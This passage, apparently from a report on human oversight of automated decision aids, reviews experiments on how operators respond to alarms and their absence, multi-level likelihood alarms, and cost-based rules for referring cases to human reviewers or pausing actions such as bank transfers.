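The later experiments are more informative because the students could check whether the lights were right. In the second, students whose green lights were right 98% of the time checked almost none of them, while those whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40%. When the third task was added, the students with 93% accuracy checked only about 9%. Even when more than a quarter of green lights were given to faulty containers, the busier students checked only about 30% of them. This is the strongest evidence in the series that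 people treat the absence of an alarm as clearance, and it again suggests that a heavier workload reduces checking.

People can be much more vigilant when misses are frequent and easy to see. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range on 40 of 80 trials. One group had an aid that announced only 8 of these 40 failures and never gave a false alarm. These students overlooked just 5% of the failures that the aid missed. But they knew what kind of error to expect, had at least 18 seconds to notice each failure, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

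An operator in the 10,000-case example has none of these advantages. She may never learn that an unflagged case was positive, and such cases are far rarer than in any of these experiments. Even the most reliable green light in Berlin was wrong about 2% of the time, roughly eighteen times as often as an unflagged case is positive in the example. These experiments therefore give reason to expect that she will treat unflagged cases as negative, but they don't measure how often she would do so when missed positives are this rare.

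### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

The distinction between compliance and reliance arose from an experiment on warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task in a simulated production plant, aided by a binary warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Meyer suggested that people might trust a warning (compliance) differently from how they trust its absence (reliance).

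In theory, operators' responses to flags and to their absence should be independent. Their trust in a red light should depend only on how often red lights are right, and the same holds for green. False alarms should then reduce only compliance with flags, and misses should reduce only reliance on their absence. A designer could choose the less harmful kind of error and know which behaviour it would weaken.

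Experiments support half of this. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an aid monitored its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, although the evidence was statistically weak. The joystick experiment was a stronger test. Its fourth group had an aid that announced all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Students in this group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 with no aid. The aid that missed failures caused no such delay.

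The students whose aid gave false alarms also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group while the aid was silent, even though it never failed to give a warning when one was needed. They were apparently watching the gauge unnecessarily. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded eye movements in an earlier drone simulation and saw the same shift of attention towards the gauges (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 2005).

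In the joystick experiment, the aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so the interruptions alone could have disrupted the tracking. The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues with blurred digits largely avoids this problem, because a red or green cue appeared on every aided trial. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these green cues in the group whose red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance on them in the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones.

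Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, but their design was poorly suited to detecting it because the groups with the least reliable red lights also had the most reliable green lights. On balance, misses do not seem to affect compliance, while false alarms probably weaken reliance as well as compliance.

Weaker reliance means that people look at the evidence for themselves, but in the joystick experiment this didn't help oversight. The students with the false alarms watched the gauge more but judged it less well, with a sensitivity of 2.04 against 3.03 for those with no aid. They also wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

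### Shifts in the operator's own criterion

So far the question has been whether people act on a flag. A flag can also change how they judge the underlying evidence. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, her ability to tell positive cases from negative ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she calls a case positive. If H is her hit rate and F her false alarm rate, and Z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

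sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

A positive criterion means that she is reluctant to say "positive", and a negative one that she is quick to do so.

Two people can be equally accurate with different criteria. Suppose two investigators each judge 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, both with a sensitivity of 1. The first has a criterion of 0.25, misses 40 of the guilty and accuses 23 of the innocent. The second has a criterion of −0.25, misses 23 and accuses 40. Each makes 63 errors and is right 68.5% of the time, so an organisation that records only accuracy can't tell them apart, even though the second accuses 17 more innocent people.

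*Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001) gave an early indication that cues can shift the criterion. Participants tended to ignore low-validity cues, but the mere presence of cues changed their general willingness to take risks.

Benk and Miller (2026) tested the effect with AI recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI assistance. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also got an explanation with signs of the AI's uncertainty, and one could also explore alternative interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

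Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who saw only the recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and uncertainty cues, meaning that both groups needed less evidence to declare that a theme was present. The group without a recommendation differed from the unaided group by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

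It isn't clear that the shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, did any harm. The baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which is very cautious, so even the largest shift left people reluctant to say "yes". If a false "yes" and a false "no" were equally bad and themes were present about half the time, the recommendations would have moved people towards the best criterion. In a criminal investigation, where a false "yes" accuses an innocent person, the same shift could be serious. Each person's criterion is also a rough estimate, because there were so few trials per person. The result for exploration without a recommendation is weaker than it looks, because 0.09 is not far from 0.19.

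The experiment also measured how readily people said that a theme was present, which differs from how readily they accepted the AI's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a measure closer to oversight. Among cases in which a person initially disagreed with the AI, it counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A person who becomes a better overseer will accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice, whereas one who only becomes more willing to defer will accept more of both.

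### Does training or information about reliability solve the problem?

Operators may need more than knowledge of the system's reliability, despite a common reply to the contrary. The Berlin students with poor alarms ignored most of them or answered an arbitrary share, even though they had learned how often the system erred. Before the first experiment proper, they practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each wrong decision. Their estimates of the system's errors were mostly close to the truth, and the researchers then showed them the actual figures.

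Knowing the predictive value can help people choose a consistent policy, but it doesn't help them distinguish true flags from false ones. In the 10,000-case example, an operator who learns that 8.3% of flags are true has a better reason to ignore them. If she learns only that the system catches 90% of positive cases, she may greatly overestimate the chance that a flag is true.

Information doesn't reliably prevent the other effects either. In the joystick experiment, students knew that their aid would err towards false alarms, but they still watched the gauge when it was silent. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the criterion shifted most in the group that saw signs of the AI's uncertainty. People who saw only a recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation, lowered their criterion further between the practice trials and the test, while unaided people did not. Those who knew more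 about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the finding may not extend to professionals.

Being able to check the alarms made a much larger difference than being told the error rates, as long as the students had time to check. Where checking is impossible, Manzey and colleagues suggest grading alarms by how likely they are to be true or, if misses are far worse than false alarms, requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already have to respond to every alarm from their collision-avoidance system. This rule prevents them from ignoring a true alarm, but also from using their own judgment to overrule a false one.

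## How many categories should there be?

A second threshold can separate barely suspicious cases from those that are almost certainly positive. In the 10,000-case example, suppose the designer splits the 1,080 flags, 90 of them true, into 200 "alarms" with 70 true cases (35%) and 880 "warnings" with 20 true cases (2.3%). The operator can now respond differently to each group, although the model is no more accurate.

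At ten minutes a check, going through all the alarms and warnings takes 180 hours and finds 90 cases, or two hours per case. Going through only the alarms takes 33 hours and finds 70 of those cases, or about 29 minutes per case. The warnings take another 147 hours and add the remaining 20, at more than seven hours per case, and the operator can decide whether that is worth it.

The split can also help an operator who has no way to check. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a needless action. With one kind of flag, ignoring them all (a loss of 900) is slightly better than acting on them all (990). With two kinds, she can act on the alarms and ignore the warnings, which costs 130 for needless actions and 200 for misses, a total of 330. (The ten positive cases that the system never flagged add the same loss each time.)

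How much a user gains from splitting flags into alarms and warnings depends on how she weighs misses against needless actions. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if she considers a miss more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless action, while acting on a warning is worthwhile if she considers it more than 43 times as bad. A user who considers a miss 50 times as bad will act on every flag, so the split makes no difference to her.

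### Probability, severity and urgency

A likelihood alarm has levels that indicate how probable a fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Their participants performed a tracking task while an automated monitor reported how likely it was that a set of numbers came from a "signal". They concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. The study had only four participants, so it demonstrates the idea more than it tests it.

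Other alarms use similar words and colours to grade severity (how bad the fault would be) or urgency (how soon someone must act). The difference matters when the operator chooses a response. Suppose that amber covers both a 5% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 100 and a 90% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 5. The expected losses are nearly equal, at 5 and 4.5, but an operator who sees only amber can't tell which response is needed. The unlikely fault calls for a check because the message is probably false, while the likely one calls for a repair because a check would seldom change the decision.

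Mixing probability with urgency causes a different mistake. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that a collision warning may be followed by an alarm if nobody acts and the distance shrinks. A likelihood alarm for a blocked valve gives only one of the two messages. An operator used to collision warnings might wait for a likelihood warning to turn into an alarm, which it may never do.

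Researchers mix the scales too. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) defines its three-state alarms by probability but also explains their benefits in terms of urgency. A designer can avoid this confusion by showing probability and severity separately, or by weighing them in advance and showing a recommended action, such as "check" or "repair".

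### Two levels against three

Wiczorek and Manzey tested likelihood alarms on 60 people in the simulated chemical plant from Manzey and colleagues' alarm experiments. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the system flagged 68, including 29 of the faulty ones. Half the participants saw a red alarm for all 68. The others saw 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of them true.

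When participants had no way to check the messages, the two-level group responded to about 70% of its alarms. The three-level group responded to 99% of its alarms and 31% of its warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions than the two-level group. People still ignored many messages, but mostly ones that were probably false.

When participants could check the containers, the third level saved time instead. The two-level group checked 92% of its alarms. The three-level group checked 92% of its warnings but only 37% of its alarms, and acted on the other alarms at once. The groups made equally few errors, and the three-level group completed more of the arithmetic orders that served as a second task. But acting on alarms without checking them slightly weakened oversight. Two of the 16 alarms were false, so in every 100 containers, a group that acts on 63% of alarms unchecked will rework about one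 sound container that a check would have cleared.

Likelihood alarms may be especially useful when faults are rare. In *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (2008), Clark and Bustamante had 40 students fly a simulated aircraft while an alarm monitored its engines. Likelihood alarms made the students more accurate in deciding which alarms to investigate, particularly when the probability of an engine fault was 10% rather than 90%.

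Ragsdale and colleagues reported a much larger effect in their nuclear simulator, but the design partly guaranteed it. Sixty students monitored alarms for two faults and decided whether to open the indicators for each. In the two-state version, an "Alarm" was right half the time. In the three-state version, an "Alarm" was right 90% of the time and a "Warning" 10% of the time. For the first fault, students' ability to respond to the right alarms was 0.47 with two states and 0.92 with three, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score near chance was to be expected with two states, because students couldn't tell true alarms from false ones before opening the indicators.

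The students' diagnoses after opening the indicators are more informative. Three states raised accuracy on the same scale from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault, and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second, whose indicators could be misleading when both faults occurred. But students tended not to respond to "Warning", even though a warning that was probably false could still have led them to information they needed. When the alarm for the first fault had three states and the alarm for the second had two, they often failed to confirm whether the first fault had occurred, which made it harder to judge the second alarm.

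### Does a fourth level help?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with two, three and four levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). Their 44 students worked in the same simulated plant and could not check the containers. All three systems flagged the same 68 of 100 containers and differed only in how they divided them into levels.

| System | Message | Number shown | Share true | Number answered |
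|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

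The fourth level would not have helped a perfect decision-maker, however. Both kinds of error lost two points, so the best policy was to answer a message only if it was more likely true than false. That policy leads to 30 errors per 100 containers with two levels and 18 with three. It also leads to 18 with four, because amber warnings were true exactly half the time, so answering them was no better or worse than ignoring them. Assuming the students chose at random which messages of each colour to answer, their response rates correspond to about 36 errors with two levels, 23 with three and 19 with four. With three levels, they answered 12 yellow warnings that they would have done better to ignore. With four, they ignored almost all the yellow warnings and came close to the best possible result.

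Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk suspected that the students were treating the four levels as two, responding to yellow as they did to green and to amber as they did to red. If so, a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work as well as the four-level system. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by comparing such an alarm with the other three systems. When the binary alarm went off, it was right 69% of the time.

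Students who used the two-level system with the higher threshold had the highest sensitivity and the fewest misses, even though their alarm missed six or seven of the 30 faulty containers and the other systems missed only one. These students responded to every alarm and took no action on green lights. Users of the other systems ignored so many true alerts that they missed more faults in total. The four-level system outperformed only the two-level system with the low threshold, and its advantage over the three-level system was not significant.

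The students collapsed the four levels, but not all in the same way. Ten of the 14 who used the four-level system ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings. About half answered at least 90% of the amber ones, and the rest answered only some of them.

These two papers may not be independent. Their systems had the same thresholds, their students' mean ages were almost identical, and the 44 students from 2014 plus one new group of 15 would make up the 59 whom Zirk and colleagues analysed. If the data overlap, the advantage of four levels over three in that sample depends on the statistical test used. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) provides separate support for this advantage. Its 48 participants made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five levels were not significantly better than four.

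The success of the high threshold also depends on how the experiment scored errors. If the penalty for a miss were nine times that for a needless repair, a student would lose 48 points per 100 containers by answering every alert from the low-threshold system and about 70 by answering every alert from the high-threshold system. But a student who answered only 38 of the low-threshold system's 68 alerts, as the two-level group did, would lose about 146. This comparison is rough, because people would probably answer more alerts if the penalty for misses were higher. It does show that a designer cannot choose a threshold by the system's errors alone, because the operator may ignore the extra true alerts that a low threshold provides.

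Zirk and colleagues doubt that developers who could be held responsible for missed faults will build alarms that miss more of them, and offer the four-level system as a compromise. That may be realistic, but a yellow warning that everyone ignores protects the developer more than the public, because the developer can show that the system flagged the fault and the blame for missing it shifts to the operator.

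### When extra levels make no difference, or do harm

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit to pilots from a third alert level. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and had to identify any that would come within three miles. Their alerting system had either two levels or three. The three-level version had a middle alert for aircraft whose closest approach would be three miles (a conflict) or four (not a conflict).

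The third level did not improve conflict detection in either experiment. In the first, it made the pilots' tracking slightly worse, with an average error of 282 compared with 265. In the second, where the system gave more false alarms, pilots using three levels detected conflicts less accurately when the tracking was difficult. In the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, three-level alerts also did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

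The pilots may have gained nothing because the third level hardly changed what the other two meant. Adding it changed how often the top alert was right from 78% to 81% in the first experiment and from 72% to 71% in the second. In the Berlin plant, by contrast, a third level raised the figure for the red alarm from 43% to 88%. The pilots' middle alert was right about half the time and covered the aircraft that were hardest to judge, so it gave them little guidance on what to do. The pilots' system also graded alerts by distance, which Wickens and Colcombe describe as information about severity. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether it was a likelihood alarm at all.

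Even in the Berlin plant, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found no advantage of likelihood alarms over binary alarms when they raised the cost of checking an alert (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*).

How many levels are useful may also depend on the system's accuracy. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes an experiment in which people searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags, 30% of which contained a target. The automated aid used either two levels ("danger" and "safe") or four ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe"). With two levels, people's sensitivity rose steadily as the aid's reliability increased from 70% to 90%. With four levels, sensitivity rose until reliability reached 80% and then fell.

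One explanation is that the labels "warning" and "possible-safe" lead people to reconsider advice that is nearly always right. But the analysis covered only 18 participants, six at each level of reliability, so one or two unusual people in the 90% group could have produced the fall. The results are therefore tentative, and the proposal that systems switch between two and four levels as their reliability changes needs a much larger test.

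### One response per category

A category is worth having if operators have a distinct response to it and carry that response out. Merging two neighbouring categories loses nothing if the right response to both is always the same. An operator who can only act or not act, and has no evidence of her own, therefore needs only one threshold, provided the designer knows how she weighs wrongly acting against wrongly failing to act. If she can also check the case before deciding, two thresholds may be useful, as in the earlier example of a middle band for review.

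Whether both thresholds are needed depends on the costs of errors and review. In the earlier case, a false flag costs 1, a miss costs 9 and a perfect review costs 0.45, so review is worthwhile between probabilities of 5% and 55%. The operator should then check the 35% alarms and leave the 2.3% warnings alone, as she would unflagged cases. Nothing in the example is certain enough to act on unchecked. If a review cost only 0.18, she should check the warnings as well. The split would then only help her decide which cases to check first, which is useful if she is likely to run out of time.

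An operator's own evidence can justify acting on a category she would usually ignore. The warning sign that raised the chance of a positive to about 5% in an unflagged file would raise it to 54% in a file labeled "warning". "Ignore this unless you have another reason for concern" is therefore a distinct response, and an operator who follows it can catch cases that neither she nor the system would have caught alone. She can follow it only if she knows that the label means something different from no label.

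She also needs to know how often each message is right. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared ways of telling people this about a threat detector with only two outputs. Sixty people tracked a target and could switch to a set of drone photographs to look for a person. One group learned the detector's predictive values (how often each output is right), another its overall success rate, and a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged). When the less accurate detector gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time. People who knew the predictive values accepted the lack of an alert without checking the photographs 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall success rate and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

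The group given the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest combined score on the two tasks, though all three groups detected threats about equally well. Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if the system is right 92% of the times it gives no alarm, people should accept its silence 92% of the time. That is doubtful, because someone who can't tell which silences are wrong does best by checking all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. Their results support labelling a category with its predictive value, for example "about 1 in 3 of these cases is positive".

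An organisation has to observe whether operators carry out the intended response. It can record how often they ignore, check or act on each category. If they treat yellow like green, as most of the students in Zirk and colleagues' study did, the organisation can merge the two and openly accept the extra misses, or give operators the time and means to check yellow cases, but adding a fifth colour would not help.

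### The middle category

A middle category can direct attention to the cases where a check is most useful. In Wiczorek and Manzey's study, participants who could open a container's data checked nearly all the warnings. Without that option, the warnings served no clear purpose, because participants could not tell which were true. They responded to some and ignored the rest. Some organisations require a check on every middle case by referring it to a person.

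Designers can also put every hard case in the middle category, which makes a system look better than it is. In the 10,000-case example, the system classifies 90% of cases correctly when every flag counts as "positive". If the designer renames the 880 warnings "unclear" and leaves them out of the count, accuracy rises to 98.5% (8,980 of the remaining 9,120 cases), even though the model has not changed. The operator now has 147 hours of unclear files to check.

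Operators may also trust a system more when it has a middle category. Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants trusted the three-level system more than the two-level one, although both flagged the same containers. They suggest that people count a false alarm as an error but don't count a false warning as one, because a warning means only that something might be wrong. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that a middle category is helping.

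If the middle category is meant to direct attention, it should include only cases where the operator can find information the system lacks. Wickens and Colcombe's middle alert covered the aircraft that were hardest to judge for the pilots as well as the system, so it directed the pilots' attention to cases where looking was least likely to resolve the uncertainty. By contrast, if a borderline file contains a document the model cannot read, the operator may be able to decide the case after ten minutes with the document.

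## When should a system signal a pause or refer a case to a person?

A referral takes a reviewer's time and delays the case, so it is worthwhile only if the review is likely to prevent enough harm. Chow (1957) studied this trade-off for machines that read printed characters, assigning a weight to each kind of error and another to a refusal to decide. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states the resulting principle, known as Chow's rule, that a model with a fixed penalty for abstaining should abstain when its expected loss is at least as large as that penalty.

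### The referral band

Suppose a wrong decision in either direction carries a loss of 100 and a review carries a loss of 10. A system that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so for a case with a calibrated score of p, it is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If the reviewer is always right, referral has the lower expected loss when 100 times that probability is more than 10. The system should therefore refer cases scored between 0.10 and 0.90 and decide the rest.

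If the reviewer errs with probability e, a referral has an expected cost of 10 + 100e. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a system should refer a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. With these costs, the system should refer when the smaller of p and 1 − p is at least 0.10 + e.

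| Reviewer's error rate | Scores to refer | Net saving from referring a case scored 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.15 to 0.85 | 35 |
| 20% | 0.30 to 0.70 | 20 |
| 40% | only 0.50 | 0 |

A reviewer who errs 40% of the time still does better than a coin toss, but the improvement is worth no more than her time. Delay also reduces the range of cases worth referring. If waiting for the review does harm worth 15, her time and the delay together count for 25, and even a perfect reviewer should get only the cases between 0.25 and 0.75.

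When one error is worse than the other, a reviewer's mistakes shrink the band unevenly. In the earlier example, a false flag counted as 1, a miss as 9 and a review as 0.45, so a perfect reviewer should see every case between 0.05 and 0.55. If she misjudges one in ten of both positive and negative cases, the band shrinks to about 0.07 to 0.25. Above 0.25 an automatic flag is better, because she would wrongly clear a tenth of the positive cases and each miss counts nine times as much as a false flag.

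### How good reviewers are on the cases they receive

The error rate in this rule is the reviewer's rate on referred cases, which may be much higher than her average. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues worked on detecting whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of images, judged against the consensus of several people, and the AI was right on 97.2%. The researchers chose two thresholds that would refer about 1% of images to a person. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it referred.

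The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 of the referred images, and they were right only about 59% of the time. The gap between 96% and 59% overstates the effect of difficulty, because the recruits were not the original volunteers and the researchers had deliberately drawn half of the 80 images from the AI's errors. But the recruits also tended to fail where the AI failed. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly but no better than chance, at 50.5%, on the errors that a review is supposed to catch.

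Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a system should consider the reviewer's strengths as well as its own when learning which cases to refer. They show that the simpler rule, which applies a fixed penalty to every referral, is a special case that assumes the reviewer is equally good at everything. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a form of melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to her.

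This makes the best use of the two decision-makers available, but it removes the human check from cases where both perform poorly. An organisation that finds such cases could look for a different reviewer or another test before automating them.

The band also depends on the quality of the scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Even good calibration on past cases helps little when a new case is unlike any of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases that could plausibly go either way, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. A band in the middle of the scale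 is designed for ambiguous cases, but an unfamiliar case can score 0.98 and not be referred, so the system needs a separate test for novelty.

Many organisations know how many reviewers they have but not what a review is worth. They can plot the error rate against the share of cases referred and choose a point that their staff can handle. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this plot as a common way to show such a system's performance. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would send people about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, and would reduce the work from 302 hours to about three. The 302 hours seems to allow ten seconds for every image. At the one second they give for an easy image, the full set would take about 30 hours, still ten times as long as the estimate with the system.

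### Advice that determines whether a review takes place

Often the operator, rather than the system, decides whether to open a review, and the system's advice affects that choice. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider whose algorithm produces a calibrated score. The provider advises a person who makes the final decision, can pay to open a review, and shares the losses from wrong decisions with the provider. Because opening a review has a start-up cost, the person switches between reviewing and not reviewing at certain threshold beliefs. The provider's best advice targets those thresholds and drops finer distinctions between scores, so the message becomes coarse even though nobody set out to simplify it.

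Suppose an error costs 100, split equally between the provider and the operator, and a review costs the operator 10 and is always right. The operator will review a case when she puts the chance of a positive between 0.20 and 0.80. The provider pays nothing for reviews, so it gains from any review that might prevent an error, including those the operator would skip.

Suppose 100 cases are scored 0.50 and 200 are scored 0.05. If the operator sees the scores, she reviews only the first group. If the provider sends the same message for all 300, the average chance of error is 0.20, which is just high enough for her to review them all. The 200 extra reviews cost 2,000 and prevent ten errors worth 1,000 in total. With a few more low-scoring cases in the pool, she would review none.

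Yang also finds that the provider may send the same message for cases on which the operator would otherwise take opposite actions. Suppose that scores of 0.05 and 0.95 are equally common. An operator who saw the scores would act on each case at once, with an average loss of 5 per case. If both scores produce the same message, her belief is 0.50, so she reviews every case, at a loss of 10 each. The average loss would be 5 if the algorithm decided alone. In Yang's model too, the person and the algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even without any error of reasoning.

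Unlike the vague message in the earlier fact-checking example, this one makes people look harder at cases that don't justify the effort.

Yang finds that shifting liability towards the decision-maker reduces these distortions. In the example, an operator who bore the full 100 would open reviews between 0.10 and 0.90, the band that minimises the total cost. The provider would then have no reason to induce more reviews. Unlike the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this liability applies to every wrong decision, so it doesn't discourage justified overrides. Yang's result is theoretical and doesn't establish that real providers design their advice this way.

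### What to show at the moment of referral

Bondi and colleagues showed people referred images with a message that the AI had deferred, with the AI's prediction, with both, or with neither. Each participant judged 20 images under each condition. People were right 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message.

That difference could decide whether the review is worthwhile. The AI was right on half of these 80 images. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, a review with no message reduces error costs by 8.4 per image, which is less than the review costs. A review with the deferral message reduces them by 11.9, which is more. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people think the image was difficult and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took.

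Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. People already agreed with the AI on most of the images it got right, so there were fewer mistakes for correct predictions to fix.

The overall harm from showing the AI's prediction depends on how often the AI is wrong on referred cases. In the experiment it was wrong on half of them by design, but in the full set of referred images it was wrong on 42%. If the effects of correct and incorrect predictions stayed the same size, showing the prediction for the full set would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, and it would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of referred cases. Bondi and colleagues doubt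 that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. The two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, but their other results followed a slightly different pattern.

Clinicians in an emergency may need help before the system is ready to give it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases. In others, a display organised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

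In the accuracy data, which cover 34 of the clinicians, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI information and recommendations as with no AI. Information alone did not significantly improve accuracy. However, the two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, and there are several reasons to doubt that the recommendations caused the improvement.

A pause signal can hold an action until someone has considered it, whereas a recommendation that arrives after the decision can do little. In 134 of 408 decisions, clinicians had already moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times. Answers settled before the end of the case were right 64% of the time with the display that gave recommendations and 55% with the other,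 although the two displays worked the same way up to that point. (The first group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer, but they were too few to explain the whole gap.) Whether the recommendation was correct did not significantly affect accuracy.

The physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed while designing the displays also disagreed about wording. Some wanted an explicit recommendation, and one said that "medium risk" would leave them asking whether the treatment was recommended. Others worried about the legal consequences of departing from a recommendation, especially if it went into the patient's record.

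A system can also show people the AI's prediction only when it is likely to help, as Noti and Chen (2022) proposed in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Giacchetta and colleagues tested their own version of this idea, described earlier, on past decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. Showing the prediction for every email lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it only where their method predicted a benefit raised accuracy to about 81% at best. Showing it where the model was most uncertain never did better than showing nothing, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the prediction will help. A referral band based only on the model's score has the same problem.

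They then ran two studies with 545 people in total, in which either the participant or the method chose when to show the AI's prediction. On noisy photographs, accuracy was 80% when the method chose and 77% when people did. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly, but people followed the advice 85% of the time when it arrived unasked and 96% of the time when they had requested it. This gap may not mean that people resent unrequested advice, since those who ask for help are probably less sure of their own answer. But a designer who tests a message only on people who requested it may overestimate its effect when the system sends it automatically.

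### What a pause must specify

"Paused for review" leaves much undecided. Take a bank that holds a transfer because it may be fraudulent.

| What the designer must settle | A possible rule for the bank |
|---|---|
| What the pause stops | This transfer only; other payments from the account continue |
| Who may release it | A trained fraud reviewer; the customer's confirmation alone is not enough |
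| What the reviewer must look at | The recipient's history, and the customer's answers in a call to a number already on file |
| What happens if nobody answers | After four hours, the bank completes or cancels the transfer according to its score |
| How the bank records the release | Reviewer, time, evidence opened, reason, and later whether the transfer proved fraudulent |

If the bank omits the fourth rule, the outcome of a paused payment will depend on the bank's backlog. When there are too few reviewers and unanswered pauses expire, the money goes out after a short delay. If the pauses never expire, the payments are in effect refused, much as a loan is when a lender treats HUD's "Refer" as a denial.

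When no reviewer is available, the system can decide paused cases by the cost-based threshold. Suppose that letting a fraud through is nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate transfer, and that the bank pauses transfers with an estimated fraud probability between 0.05 and 0.55. Without a reviewer, it should cancel the paused transfers above 0.10 and complete those below. Treating all the paused transfers the same way would be wrong for some of them.

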